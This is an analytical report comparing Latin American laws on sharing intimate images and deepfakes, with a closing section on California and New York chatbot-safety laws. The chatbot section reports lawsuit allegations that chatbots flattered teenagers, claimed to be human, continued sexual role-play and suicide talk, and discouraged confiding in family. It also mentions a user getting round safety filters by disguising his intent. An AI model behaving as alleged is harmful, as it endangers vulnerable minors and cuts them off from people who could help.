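Nobody has published a reliable count of the fakes. Students first spoke of about 50,000 edited photos on his iPad. The complainants' lawyer, Valeria Martínez Mondragón, later gave a total of 166,900 photos and 2,012 videos, but that figure includes everything on the device. Rodríguez Campos, a columnist who supports the students, writes that some of the intimate pictures were real and others altered.

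Eight women complained to the Mexico City prosecutor's office, which opened eight case files. Diego N went to prison to await trial and also faced a charge of human trafficking in the form of child pornography, according to Día a Día. In December 2024 a judge acquitted him in the first trial, which concerned two of the eight women. Martínez Mondragón said the judge did not consider the files on the iPad sufficient evidence, according to El Venezolano (2024).

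A week later President Claudia Sheinbaum responded that using AI to sexualise a woman's image was a new form of violence and that the law should make it a crime, El Cronista reported. The lawyer had described a problem of proof, however, and a new definition does not help a prosecutor who cannot show who made a picture, who sold it or whom it depicts. A new definition would be the right remedy if the judge had acquitted because the law did not cover fakes. The students and the school had secured the iPad before prosecutors became involved, which lets a defence lawyer question how people handled it, though it is unclear whether that affected the ruling.

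A bill in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) cites the polytechnic case as a recent example of the problem, and the reform now in the Senate grew from the same concern. But the reform also fits the case poorly because it would amend the federal offence, while Mexico City's prosecutors normally use the city's code, which has its own chapter on sexual privacy. The new federal offence would probably not apply if another student did the same thing in the same school. Only the reform's part on images of children would, because it changes a national trafficking law that state prosecutors also use.

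Diego N's conviction came under that trafficking law. In May 2025 a judge sentenced him to five years for trafficking in the form of child pornography, according to a statement by the students' collective summarised in Ground News' *Sentenced to Five Years in Prison Diego N*. James Strahler's sentence in the United States also rested mostly on older offences. According to Pérez Nazario, the complainants' lawyer was still seeking a conviction for violation of sexual privacy. The judgments are hard to obtain. Someone filed a freedom-of-information request for public versions of all of them, and the matter reached InfoCDMX, the city's transparency institute.

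### Complaints, cases and convictions

One of the few clear figures comes from Guanajuato, where Noticias NPI reports 861 complaints between June 2019, when the state's offence took effect, and May 2022, or about 287 a year. León, Irapuato, Celaya, Salamanca and the state capital account for 73% of them.

The national statistics office, INEGI, runs a survey on online harassment that includes women who never went to the police. More than a fifth of women who use the internet experience online harassment in a given year, according to a bill in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2026). In 2024 the total was 10.6 million women (Hoy Tamaulipas, *Buscan frenar violencia contra mujeres mediante inteligencia artificial en México*, 2026). Comparing such totals with the number of complaints or convictions, as campaigners and legislators often do, is misleading because the survey counts insults, unwanted messages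 and fake accounts, most of which are not violations of sexual privacy.

If one in a hundred of the harassed women had an intimate image shared, that would be 106,000 women a year in Mexico and about 5,300 in Guanajuato, which has around a twentieth of the population. The state's 287 complaints would then represent about one case in eighteen. If the proportion were one in a thousand, Guanajuato would have about 530 cases, and more than half of the victims would have complained. These comparisons are rough, partly because the complaints predate the survey. The reporting rate is probably low, as everyone assumes, but estimating it requires knowing what proportion of harassed women had an intimate image shared, which the headline survey figure does not show.

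The outcomes of complaints are even less clear. Bolaños reports that 17% of one set of digital violence files had ended in an alternative outcome or an early termination, while others were still open. In Mexican procedure, an alternative outcome can be an agreement to compensate the victim, and an early termination is a shortened trial in which the accused admits guilt and gets a lighter sentence, so some of the 17% may be convictions. Bolaños also writes that victims sometimes have to collect the first evidence themselves, and that investigators struggle to confirm who was behind an account.

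In February 2023 a federal deputy, Laura Imelda Pérez Segura, said that prosecutors in Jalisco did not investigate these complaints, although the state had passed its reform in 2020 (Hoja de Ruta's *En Jalisco la “Ley Olimpia” no se ejerce* (2023)). The headline gives no figures to support the accusation, and politicians have their own reasons to criticise a state prosecutor. In Mexico City, a January 2024 request for the number of files opened under the chapter on sexual privacy also ended in an appeal (InfoCDMX, 2024). The 2026 bill would require the federal government to collect national data on how often digital violence occurs and how cases end, which suggests that its sponsor considers the present figures inadequate.

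Legislators have mostly answered weak enforcement with longer sentences. In 2023 a deputy proposed six to twelve years for the federal offence (Cámara de Diputados' *Piden aumentar penas a 12 años de cárcel* (2023)). The difficulties come before sentencing, in identifying the offender and proving the act, and none of the figures suggests that sentences are too short. Longer sentences could make things worse by removing one way a victim can now get a result without a full trial. The national code of criminal procedure allows a judge to suspend a trial on conditions, such as compensation, only if the midpoint of the sentence range is no more than five years. The midpoint for the basic federal offence is four and a half years. It would rise to six under the AI bill and nine under the 2023 proposal, which would rule out suspension.

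### The argument about criminal law

Feminists in Mexico disagree about whether prison is the right response. Sceptics object to how police, prosecutors and prisons treat women. Documenta (2026) published a feminist network's report on violence within the justice system, based partly on interviews in Jalisco, the State of Mexico and Mexico City. The network describes its perspective as anti-punitive, and the report includes chapters on abuse by institutions and torture by state agents. It covers criminal justice in general, not the Ley Olimpia, but the objection also applies to the law. Officials laughed at Coral Melo when she first dealt with the system, and her reform sends other victims to the same offices.

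Supporters of prosecution describe some of the same problems. Rodríguez Campos condemned the acquittal in the polytechnic case and wrote that the process had harmed the students again. She wants prosecutors to do the job properly, while the sceptics doubt that they will. Saurez Gracia takes a middle position, calling the reforms an important advance but arguing that criminal law is not enough without prevention, digital education and cooperation from platforms. Interviews and individual cases support the claim that the process can hurt victims, but nobody in this debate seems to have measured how often it does, or whether victims who avoid the courts do better.

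Campaigners reply that the law's main achievement was to name the harm. Pérez Nazario argues that people used to treat the sharing of such videos as entertainment and blame the woman, and that the reforms made it a crime victims could report. Some data supports the claim about reporting, since 861 people in Guanajuato complained of the new offence. But there were no earlier complaints of that offence to compare with, so the figure cannot show how many of these people would otherwise have stayed silent. Some might have reported threats or extortion instead.

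The law's effect on attitudes is harder to measure. ALIGN (2024) studied how the "Ley Olimpia movement" affected social norms in state institutions, civil society, and social media and television companies between 2013 and 2023. It used that term for both the activists' work and the law's entry into force. Grouping them makes sense as history because they happened together, but it means the study cannot show how much of any change came from the criminal offence. Years of marches, school talks and news coverage might have changed attitudes without anyone going to prison. A survey that asked the same questions in states that adopted the offence early and in states that adopted it late would have helped, and researchers could have run one between Puebla's adoption in 2018 and that of the last states.

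The campaigners have also supported measures outside criminal law. On 25 November 2026, the international day against violence towards women, Coral Melo welcomed a guide to women's digital rights and safety written jointly by civil organisations, international bodies and platforms (Hernández, 2026, *Presentan Guía de Derechos y Seguridad Digital para las Mujeres*). Working with platforms is closer to what R3D asked for when the bill was in the Senate than any of the proposals for longer sentences.

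## Digital violence laws in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Panama

In an essay published by Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, Coral Melo writes that the Ley Olimpia recognises digital violence in law and makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent. She says campaigners took the idea from Mexico to Argentina, Panama, Colombia and Ecuador, and that Colombia was about to become the fourth country to adopt it. But most of the countries that took up the idea have done only one of these two things. Brazil, which she does not mention, introduced much of the same content through laws named after other women.

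### Argentina's Ley Olimpia

Argentina's Congress passed its Ley Olimpia in October 2023, and the vote in the Chamber of Deputies was unanimous, according to the newspaper La Voz. Unlike Mexico's federal decree, Argentina's Law 27.736 has Coral Melo's name in its title, as printed in the official gazette. The law amends a 2009 statute on violence against women and does not create any new crimes.

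The Argentine law defines digital violence much more broadly than Mexico's offence. It covers sharing intimate images "real or edited", so it plainly includes fake nudes, which Mexico's federal offence leaves in doubt. It also covers harassment, spying on a woman's accounts, stealing her data, misogynist hate speech, sexist stereotypes and any future "cyberattack" that affects the rights the statute protects. The conduct must be based on gender and meant to cause harm. A similarly loose definition was one reason a court struck down Nova Scotia's first cyberbullying act. Argentina's does less damage because nobody goes to prison under it, but a judge can order a platform to delete whatever meets the definition, which on paper could include a sexist joke posted to hurt a woman. The drafting was also careless in places. One clause refers to violence in "the analogue digital space", apparently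 because someone left out an "and".

The practical part of the law is a set of protective orders. A judge can order the alleged aggressor to stop harassing the woman online or contacting her through any app, and can order a platform to delete material at a specific web address. The platform must then keep the related data for 90 days, renewable once, and keep the order secret during that time. Courts can serve the order on a foreign company through its representative in Argentina. An Argentine woman can ask for a removal order without a criminal case, whereas in Mexico the order has to be connected with an investigation. In both countries, somebody has to find the address of every copy.

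The preserved data is meant for later proceedings against the culprit. Sharing an adult's image is not itself a crime, so there may be no criminal case to use the data in unless the culprit also made threats, demanded money or broke into an account. The victim could still sue for damages.

Much of the rest of the law depends on the executive. It provides for a free helpline and requires the authority responsible for the 2009 statute to compile reliable statistics from the complaints it receives. Seven weeks after the gazette published the law, Javier Milei became president, and his government dissolved the women's ministry. It also voted against a United Nations resolution on protecting women and children, according to El Cronista's *La OEA presenta un plan para contrarrestar la violencia de género digital*. Provisions that rely on a ministry to collect statistics are more vulnerable to a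 change of government than a criminal offence is.

Campaigners take their figures from other sources. Minelli (2025), in *Lo virtual es real*, cites an Amnesty International figure that one woman in three had suffered violence on social media. Of those, 59% had received sexual or misogynist messages, which is about a fifth of all the women. Like the headline figure from Mexico's survey, these figures do not measure how many women had an intimate image shared, or how many asked a judge to remove one.

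### The missing crime

Argentine campaigners always intended the Ley Olimpia to have a companion, a bill known as the Ley Belén. It is named after Belén San Román, a 25-year-old police officer and mother of two in Bragado, Buenos Aires province, who killed herself in late 2020 after someone extorted her and spread her intimate images. The bill would punish this kind of conduct with three months to two years in prison and a fine. Argentine judges can suspend a first sentence of up to three years, so few first offenders would go to prison.

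La Voz's *Diputados avanza la Ley Olimpia* reports that the bill arose from San Román's case. In the bill's statement of reasons, its sponsor, the deputy Mónica Macha (2022), writes that it is based on a text the Senate approved in 2020. She changed that text using earlier bills, a committee's minority opinion of 10 November 2020, Mexican and Spanish law, and the city of Buenos Aires's code of minor offences. San Román died in December 2020, so much of the material is older than the case that gave the bill its name, as with many of the American laws that Fanarraga studied.

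The older material fits this case well. The bill covers obtaining intimate images, sharing them and using them for extortion, and San Román suffered both extortion and sharing. It also covers sexual deepfakes.

Cámara de Diputados' *Ley Belén* (2024) reproduces a version that opens by adding the new offences to the list of crimes that Argentine prosecutors can pursue only if the victim complains. Argentina's sponsors borrowed from Mexican law but here departed from it on a point that R3D had criticised.

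The bill had not passed when Minelli wrote in 2025, even though two committees had already agreed on a single draft after comparing all the proposals and hearing specialists in digital violence. Another deputy's bill, filed in the Cámara de Diputados (2024), revives that draft. Congress had easily passed a law to protect victims but struggled to pass one to punish offenders, the opposite of what the theory of crime control theater predicts.

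Some local governments have acted in the meantime. The city of Buenos Aires and Chaco province treat sharing intimate images as a minor offence rather than a crime, and a senator in Buenos Aires province proposed the same in September 2024. Whether a victim can have the culprit punished therefore depends partly on where she lives.

A third Argentine bill, presented in August 2025, is named after Ema Bondaruk, a 15-year-old who killed herself in 2024 after intimate images of her spread at school. It also creates no criminal offence, but would set up a national programme to help schools prevent such cases, detect them and support the pupils involved. Campaigners published a practical guide for schools alongside the bill. Of the three Argentine texts, it focuses most closely on the setting where the harm happened.

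### Colombia's bills

Colombian legislators have been trying to pass a law on digital gender violence since November 2022, when senators filed two bills within three weeks of each other. Congress merged them. A Colombian bill must pass four votes, a committee vote and a full-chamber vote in each house. The merged bill had passed three by May 2024 but died because the last debate never took place, according to *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2026), a report in Gaceta del Congreso, the official journal of Congress.

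After the bill failed, its sponsors held six working meetings in August and September 2024 with women's groups, ministries and free-speech organisations. The press-freedom foundation FLIP and the digital-rights group Karisma both wanted a tighter definition of "intimate material", because a vague one could be used against journalists. Karisma also asked which authority would handle complaints, especially in places where it is already hard to file one. The technology ministry replied that it neither regulates platforms nor receives complaints, and the equality ministry thought that preventive measures already existed and that no new committees were needed.

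The new bill's scope then changed twice. The Senate text printed in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025) shows that senators changed the title from punishing digital gender violence in general to punishing the sharing of intimate material. After a public hearing in November 2025, recorded in Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública Número 20 de 2025* (2026), the rapporteurs in the House of Representatives widened the scope again to cover all gender violence committed through technology. Several of the groups at the hearing had asked Congress not to limit the law to image sharing, and had also asked for a precise crime. The rapporteurs tried to do both by building a broad law on prevention and support around a narrow offence.

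The text published in May 2026 would punish anyone who publishes, spreads, distributes or exchanges sexual images, audio or video without the consent of the person who appears in them. The sentence would be 16 to 54 months in prison plus a fine, increased by between a third and a half if the victim is under 18. The text exempts material that is evidence of a possible crime, or that someone uses to denounce gender violence publicly, as long as the victim agrees. The exception matters in Colombia because women there have used public denunciation, known as *escrache*, against men whom the courts had not punished.

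The bill's definitions exclude matters of public interest from "intimate sexual material", but that phrase appears only in the title of the offence. The prohibition refers instead to images "of sexual content", so a journalist would have to persuade a judge that the definition limits the crime. The offence also does not mention AI, and a defence lawyer could argue that a woman does not "appear" in a picture that puts her face on an invented body. Mexico's legislators had been arguing over the same gap since at least 2025.

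Platforms would have to set up a rapid response procedure for victims who want material removed, but it would cover only material that breaks the company's own rules. The article sets no deadline or fine. A company that already takes such requests would have little to change. Separately, a judge could order search engines and social networks to hide an image during a criminal case.

The report reads as if several people had written it without consulting each other. One passage argues that Colombia can deal with the problem under existing laws, and the next recommends creating a new crime. Another praises an online "right to be forgotten" as an essential tool for victims, but the rapporteurs' own text leaves it out. The bill had been debated for years, which shows that slow drafting can also be poor.

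A separate Colombian bill is called Ley Olimpia. Coral Melo, who presented it with the representative Ana Rogelia Monsalve, writes that it would cover AI-made images and amend both the criminal code and the main law on violence against women. In 2024 Monsalve had also signed the unnamed bill, which advanced further than Ley Olimpia.

### Rulings in place of a statute

Colombia's Constitutional Court has filled part of the gap through the *tutela*, a fast procedure that anyone can use to defend a fundamental right. In *Sentencia T-280/22* (2022), the court urged Congress to legislate, and it has repeated the appeal several times since. The rapporteurs treat the 2022 ruling as their main reason for the new crime. In July 2026 the court held that sharing intimate material without consent is both digital and sexual violence, according to Noticias RCN's *Corte Constitucional pide castigar como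 delito la difusión de contenido íntimo* (2026).

Radio Santa Fe's *Corte Constitucional reitera llamado al Congreso para que regule penalmente la difusión* (2026) describes the latest case, which shows what a court can do without a statute. A woman called Angela in the ruling made adult videos for a living and kept this from her family to protect her daughter. Her former partner got into her devices without permission, took intimate videos and gave them to his new partner, and Angela faced threats that they would be published. The new partner told the court that she did not intend to publish them. The judges replied that Angela's safety could not depend on the goodwill of someone who still had the files. They ordered the former partner and his new partner to delete every copy, including those in cloud storage, and sent the case to prosecutors as possible extortion or coercion.

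The court also held that consent must be specific and that a person can withdraw it. Agreeing to show a video on one platform to one audience does not allow anyone else to use it for another purpose. This protects adult performers, who are often poorly protected by laws that depend on whether a picture was private.

The proposed crime might have covered handing the videos to the new partner, as a form of distribution, but it would not have covered keeping them or threatening to publish them. The judges went further on this point than the bill they were asking Congress to pass.

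To use a *tutela*, the victim must know whom to accuse and bring the case herself. A person who ignores the ruling can be jailed for contempt, but the court cannot punish what the person did before the ruling. The court found in November 2026 that Colombia still had no specific crime for such conduct. It asked Congress to address the matter in its next session and ordered the ombudsman and the technology ministry to write a guide on prevention.

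The number of such cases is unknown. Coral Melo refers to more than three thousand victims in Colombia but does not explain the figure. The 2026 bill would require national statistics and a yearly report to Congress, which would be useful even if Congress never created the proposed crime.

### Brazil's laws under other names

In May 2012, intimate photos of the Brazilian actress Carolina Dieckmann appeared online after hackers got into her email and tried to extort money from her. In November, Congress passed what Brazilians call the Carolina Dieckmann Law. Deputies had already introduced the bill in 2011 as a milder alternative to an older cybercrime bill that many internet users opposed.

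The law made it a crime to break into someone's device by getting past a security mechanism in order to obtain, alter or destroy data. The basic sentence was three months to a year. It was longer if the intruder obtained private communications, and longer still if the intruder passed them on. The law covered the actress's case, but not that of a woman whose former boyfriend shared pictures she had sent him, since he had not broken into anything. It arguably did not cover an unlocked phone either. In 2021 Congress dropped the security-mechanism requirement and raised the basic sentence to between one and four years.

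Other laws gradually dealt with the more common case. Since 2014 platforms have been liable if they fail to remove nude or sexual images after the person shown notifies them, even without a court order. In September 2018 sharing such images without consent became a crime with a sentence of one to five years, increased if the offender is a current or former partner or wanted revenge. The law exempts journalism, science and culture if the victim cannot be identified. That December another law, often called the Rose Leonel Law after a journalist whose former partner spread intimate pictures of her, made it a crime to record intimate scenes without permission or to make a montage that places someone in one. It also amended the Maria da Penha Law, Brazil's domestic violence statute, which is itself named after a survivor.

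In 2018 Brazil made it a crime to create fake nudes, while Mexico's Senate was still considering whether to do the same in September 2026. Brazil took six years to move from a law that fitted one actress's case to one that covered most victims.

The next scandal began on 6 August 2025, when the influencer Felipe Bressanim Pereira, known as Felca, published a video about adults who profit from sexualised videos of children, and about the recommendation systems that lead viewers to more of them. Tens of millions of people watched it. Two weeks later the Chamber of Deputies passed a bill on protecting children online. The Senate approved the final text within days, and President Lula signed it on 17 September. Some Brazilians call it the Felca Law, though Felca exposed the harm and was not its victim.

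The bill dated from 2022 and the Senate had passed a version in 2024, so its enactment six weeks after the video was less hasty than it looks. This is close to Kingdon's policy window, in which public attention creates an opening for an existing proposal. The statute bans platforms from promoting or making money from content that sexualises children, which was the subject of the video. Platforms must also remove material that violates children's rights when victims, prosecutors or child protection groups notify them, and report apparent sexual abuse to the authorities.

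The statute also goes well beyond what the video covered. Social networks must link the accounts of users up to 16 to a parent or guardian, and services with content unsuitable for children must check ages with a method more reliable than self-declaration. Paid random rewards are banned in games that children are likely to play. The age checks are most open to a charge of overbreadth, since adults have to prove their age too.

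The national data protection authority, which the government strengthened for the purpose, enforces the law. It can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. The cap limits fines for companies that earn more than 500 million reais there, including the largest platforms. The law has been in force only since March 2026, so it is too early to tell whether children see or suffer less abuse.

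### What the name carried

The laws and bills differ most on the crime of sharing an adult's intimate image, which Coral Melo treats as half of the Ley Olimpia:

| Country | Prison term | Status | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico (federal) | 3 to 6 years | in force since 2021 | disputed |
| Argentina | 3 months to 2 years | bill, not passed as of 2025 | covered by the bill |
| Brazil | 1 to 5 years | in force since 2018 | separate crime of making a montage |
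| Colombia | 16 to 54 months | bill, not law as of November 2026 | not mentioned |

Argentina adopted the Olimpia name without the crime, while Brazil has the crime without the name. The term "digital violence" did spread, as did the idea that it is a form of violence against women and the use of court orders that identify material by its web address. Law 27.736 has become a model in its own right within Argentina, where a later bill in the Cámara de Diputados (2026) follows it rather than the Mexican original.

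Argentina's sponsors drew on Mexican and Spanish statutes, and Colombia's drew on court rulings and consultation. Neither group's published reasons rely on complaints or convictions in Mexico, so the sponsors seem to have learned more from the wording of other laws than from their results.

The Organization of American States has also drawn up a model law on digital violence against women, which governments can adopt without naming it after a person. This might make the content of national laws more uniform, but the model law is no better tested than the statutes it draws on.

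Panama is the hardest country to classify. Minelli lists it with Mexico and Argentina as a country where activists had won similar rules, and Coral Melo implies the same by saying that Colombia would be the fourth, but neither describes what Panama adopted. The Mexican and Argentine laws differ so much that Panama's inclusion does not show whether a victim there could have anyone prosecuted.

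## Chatbot laws passed after teenagers' deaths

Most deepfake and digital violence laws punish a person who misuses technology. When a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, there is usually no such person, so families have sued the companies that built the chatbots. Legislators have likewise put duties on companies. California has passed two such laws, one of them named after a victim. New York has passed one that is stricter in several ways and is not named after a victim.

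### What the families allege

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the characters drew her son into romantic and sexual role-play, claimed to be real people, and continued the conversations when he wrote about suicide, without alerting anyone. Character.AI offered condolences, pointed to new safety features and argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters say. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. That November the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle, so no court has decided whether Garcia's allegations are true.

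Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT took on the "role of confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They say OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material, but let their son's continue. They also allege that the chatbot's flattery and its memory of personal details made him dependent on it, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their *First Amended Complaint* treats ChatGPT as a defective product that lacked proper warnings.

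OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder, the company argues that Raine broke the terms of use and got around the safety filters by disguising his intentions, and that ChatGPT pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replies that OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about how much it flattered users.

Both accounts could be largely true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still carry on the conversation. If so, a law that only requires referrals would mandate something OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI reports that a court has coordinated a number of such cases in California, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine's alongside several others.

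### California's first law

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, after Garcia sued and before Raine died. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide, that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

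A company that offers such a chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to have sex. This last requirement does not cover most written role-play, which was central to Garcia's complaint.

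Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at the same time. In his veto message, he objected that it could "effectively ban" chatbots for young people and promised to work on a new bill the following year.

### Adam's Law

The new bill, SB 1119, was also by Padilla. Its legislative history resembles that of many laws in Fanarraga's study, because legislators had introduced both SB 243 and AB 1064 before Raine died. SB 1119 was not especially rushed. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in April 2026 in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did so in July in its own *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The bill passed by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

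The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies either to determine each user's age or to treat everyone as a child. Apps can rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For browser users, Eichen and Leong expect the state to accept methods such as facial analysis or government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age. The rules for protecting children therefore also place some of the burden on adults.

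Companies that admit children must do much more from July 2027:

- They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, reduce those risks, and publish a child safety policy.
- By default, a child can chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with push notifications off and no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, except that a company may turn memory on for users aged 16 or 17 if it has effective safeguards.
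- They must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, flattering excessively, claiming to be human, and discouraging a child from telling an adult about a worry.

A company can comply without alerting parents to a threat of suicide or self-harm. If it determines that the threat is credible and imminent, it must notify the parent (if the accounts are linked and the alert would not endanger the child), give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It has to tell a parent only if it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, and then only if practicable.

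The drafters also seem to have left a gap that one more sentence in the bill would have closed. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. As written, California will have no requirement for break reminders and no specific rule on sexual content for minors in the first half of 2027. The general suicide protocol stays in force, and large companies are unlikely to remove safeguards for six months.

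### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's 2025 companion chatbot law includes duties to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis centre and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, during her re-election campaign (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). That law, Senate Bill 9051B, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

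The New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, except tools such as customer service bots that cannot discuss anything else. It bans 12 features for users under 18. Chatbots may not promote suicide or encourage secrecy, two bans that closely match the families' allegations. They also may not flatter, express personal opinions, or imply a professional relationship with the user. A homework helper that tells a pupil "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might break the law. California requires reasonable measures, but New York's ban has no such qualification, and each violation can cost $25,000.

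The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from using important tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. This exaggerates, because a company can keep its young users if it removes the restricted features. But no developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never express an opinion, so a cautious company may exclude teenagers altogether.

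Two of the bans could also get in the way of suicide prevention. A chatbot may not go beyond a direct response to ask a minor unprompted questions about feelings, which on its face rules out asking a withdrawn teenager whether something is wrong. It also may not use what the minor said about mental health in an earlier session, or more than twelve hours ago. If a boy wrote about suicide on Monday, the chatbot would have to ignore it on Tuesday. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, but New York's has none. The attorney general can write regulations that might solve the problem, though a regulation cannot easily contradict the statute.

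### Matching the duties to the allegations

| Alleged failure | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) | New York (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide continued | referral to a crisis service | referral, and reasonable measures against encouragement | ban on promoting or facilitating suicide |
| Parents did not know | no duty | alert to a linked parent, or a crisis line for the child | no duty |
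| Romantic or sexual role-play | images and direct encouragement only | reasonable measures against both | ban on sexual content and on implying a relationship |
| Claims to be human | disclosure | reasonable measures and regular notices | ban |
| Flattery and dependence | no duty | reasonable measures | ban |
| Memory of personal details | no duty | off by default under 16, allowed with safeguards from 16 | ban on using most of it later |
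| Hours of use | reminder every three hours | two hours a day by default | no limit |

Adam's Law fits the two cases well, better than SB 243 does. The daily limit would have applied to Raine unless a parent had changed it. The ban on memory might not have applied, because Raine was 16 and the law would have let OpenAI keep memory on if it had effective safeguards. The rules on romance and on chatbots claiming to be human address most of what Garcia described.

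It still has gaps. The two-hour limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from independent safety audits until 2032, an exemption that almost certainly would have covered Character.AI. Adults get only the general protocol from SB 243, although some of the coordinated California cases concern adults. One is a suit by First County Bank on behalf of the estate of an elderly woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT.

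Other parts of the law go beyond what the families allege, such as the bans on selling children's data and on using what a child says in a chat to target advertising. These rules restrict business practices and barely affect lawful speech, so they are less worrying than New York's ban on opinions. The free-speech tests that judges applied to deepfake laws will matter for both states, because rules about what a chatbot may say regulate speech based on its content.

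### OpenAI's support

Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly, and then endorsed it. A year earlier the company had backed efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

A cynic would say that OpenAI helped weaken the law and then took credit for it. The bill summaries reproduced in CalMatters (2026) show that later versions dropped a general duty not to expose minors to an unreasonable risk of harm, a provision letting families seek punitive damages, and a requirement that the attorney general publish a yearly report on the audits. OpenAI already offered parental controls and notifications, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer.

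On a more charitable reading, the scandal did what Kingdon and other optimists expect, by making it too damaging for a powerful industry to keep resisting. OpenAI accepted age checks, a daily limit on use and a right for parents to sue, none of which helps it sell more subscriptions. The exemption from audits also favours its smaller competitors.

Nobody outside the negotiations knows who asked for which change to the bill. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved, and the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) shows that business groups opposed the March draft unless legislators amended it. Forlini also writes that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not admit minors. That is not quite right, because companies that exclude minors must still check ages and publish how they do it.

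Adam's Law lost some ways of punishing companies but kept nearly all of its specific duties. In Amy Boyer's Law, by contrast, industry exceptions removed most of the protection, and the victim's family turned against the measure.

### How many alerts would be right

Suppose a company monitors 1,000,000 teenagers, of whom 5,000 are at serious risk. Its system detects 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

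true alerts = 5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500

false alerts = 995,000 × 0.02 = 19,900

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 alerts, or 18%, are correct, and the system misses 500 teenagers who are at risk. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%. If the 2% false alarm rate is monthly and false alarms occur at random, more than a fifth of the teenagers who are not at risk would trigger an alert within a year.

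Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alert does. A mistaken message suggesting that a parent check in does little harm, and most parents would put up with four of them for one that might save a child. A mistaken visit from the police can do more harm. An alert can also reveal something a teenager has good reason to hide, such as being gay in a hostile family. Repeated mistakes may lead parents to ignore alerts or teenagers to stop confiding in the chatbot. The law's threshold of a credible and imminent threat will probably reduce false alarms, but it will also miss more children whose danger is less obvious.

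There is little evidence on any of these figures. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If only 0.15% of the teenagers in the example were at risk, 6% of the alerts would be right. But the estimate covers users of all ages and leaves out anyone OpenAI's own detection system missed.

The closest published comparison is software that scans pupils' school accounts. In 2025 the Associated Press examined about 1,200 alerts that one such program, Gaggle, had sent to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. About one alert in three was right, which is a higher share than in the example. But the alerts also covered matters such as violence, and nobody knows how many pupils in trouble the program missed.

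There is even less evidence on parental alerts. OpenAI alerts parents to safety concerns if they have linked their account to their child's, but it does not seem to have published how many alerts it has sent, how many were right, or what the parents did. Studies of Megan's Law suggest that warnings work poorly when the recipient has nothing definite to do. A parent who learns that their own child may be suicidal has a much clearer task than one who gets a leaflet about a neighbour, so there is some reason to expect parental alerts to work better.

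### Who can enforce the laws

Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law moves the duties towards children into a chapter without that minimum. A child or parent can sue for actual damages, but can recover for emotional harm only if the child suffered serious distress. Fixed sums kept the Video Privacy Protection Act in use for decades, and without them few lawyers will take a case over a missing reminder or a broken time limit. Families of children who die or are badly hurt can still sue, and they keep other claims, such as negligence.

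Families who sue also lose privacy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that these cases involve sensitive personal information, and The Decoder reports that the company warned it would have to reveal "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health.

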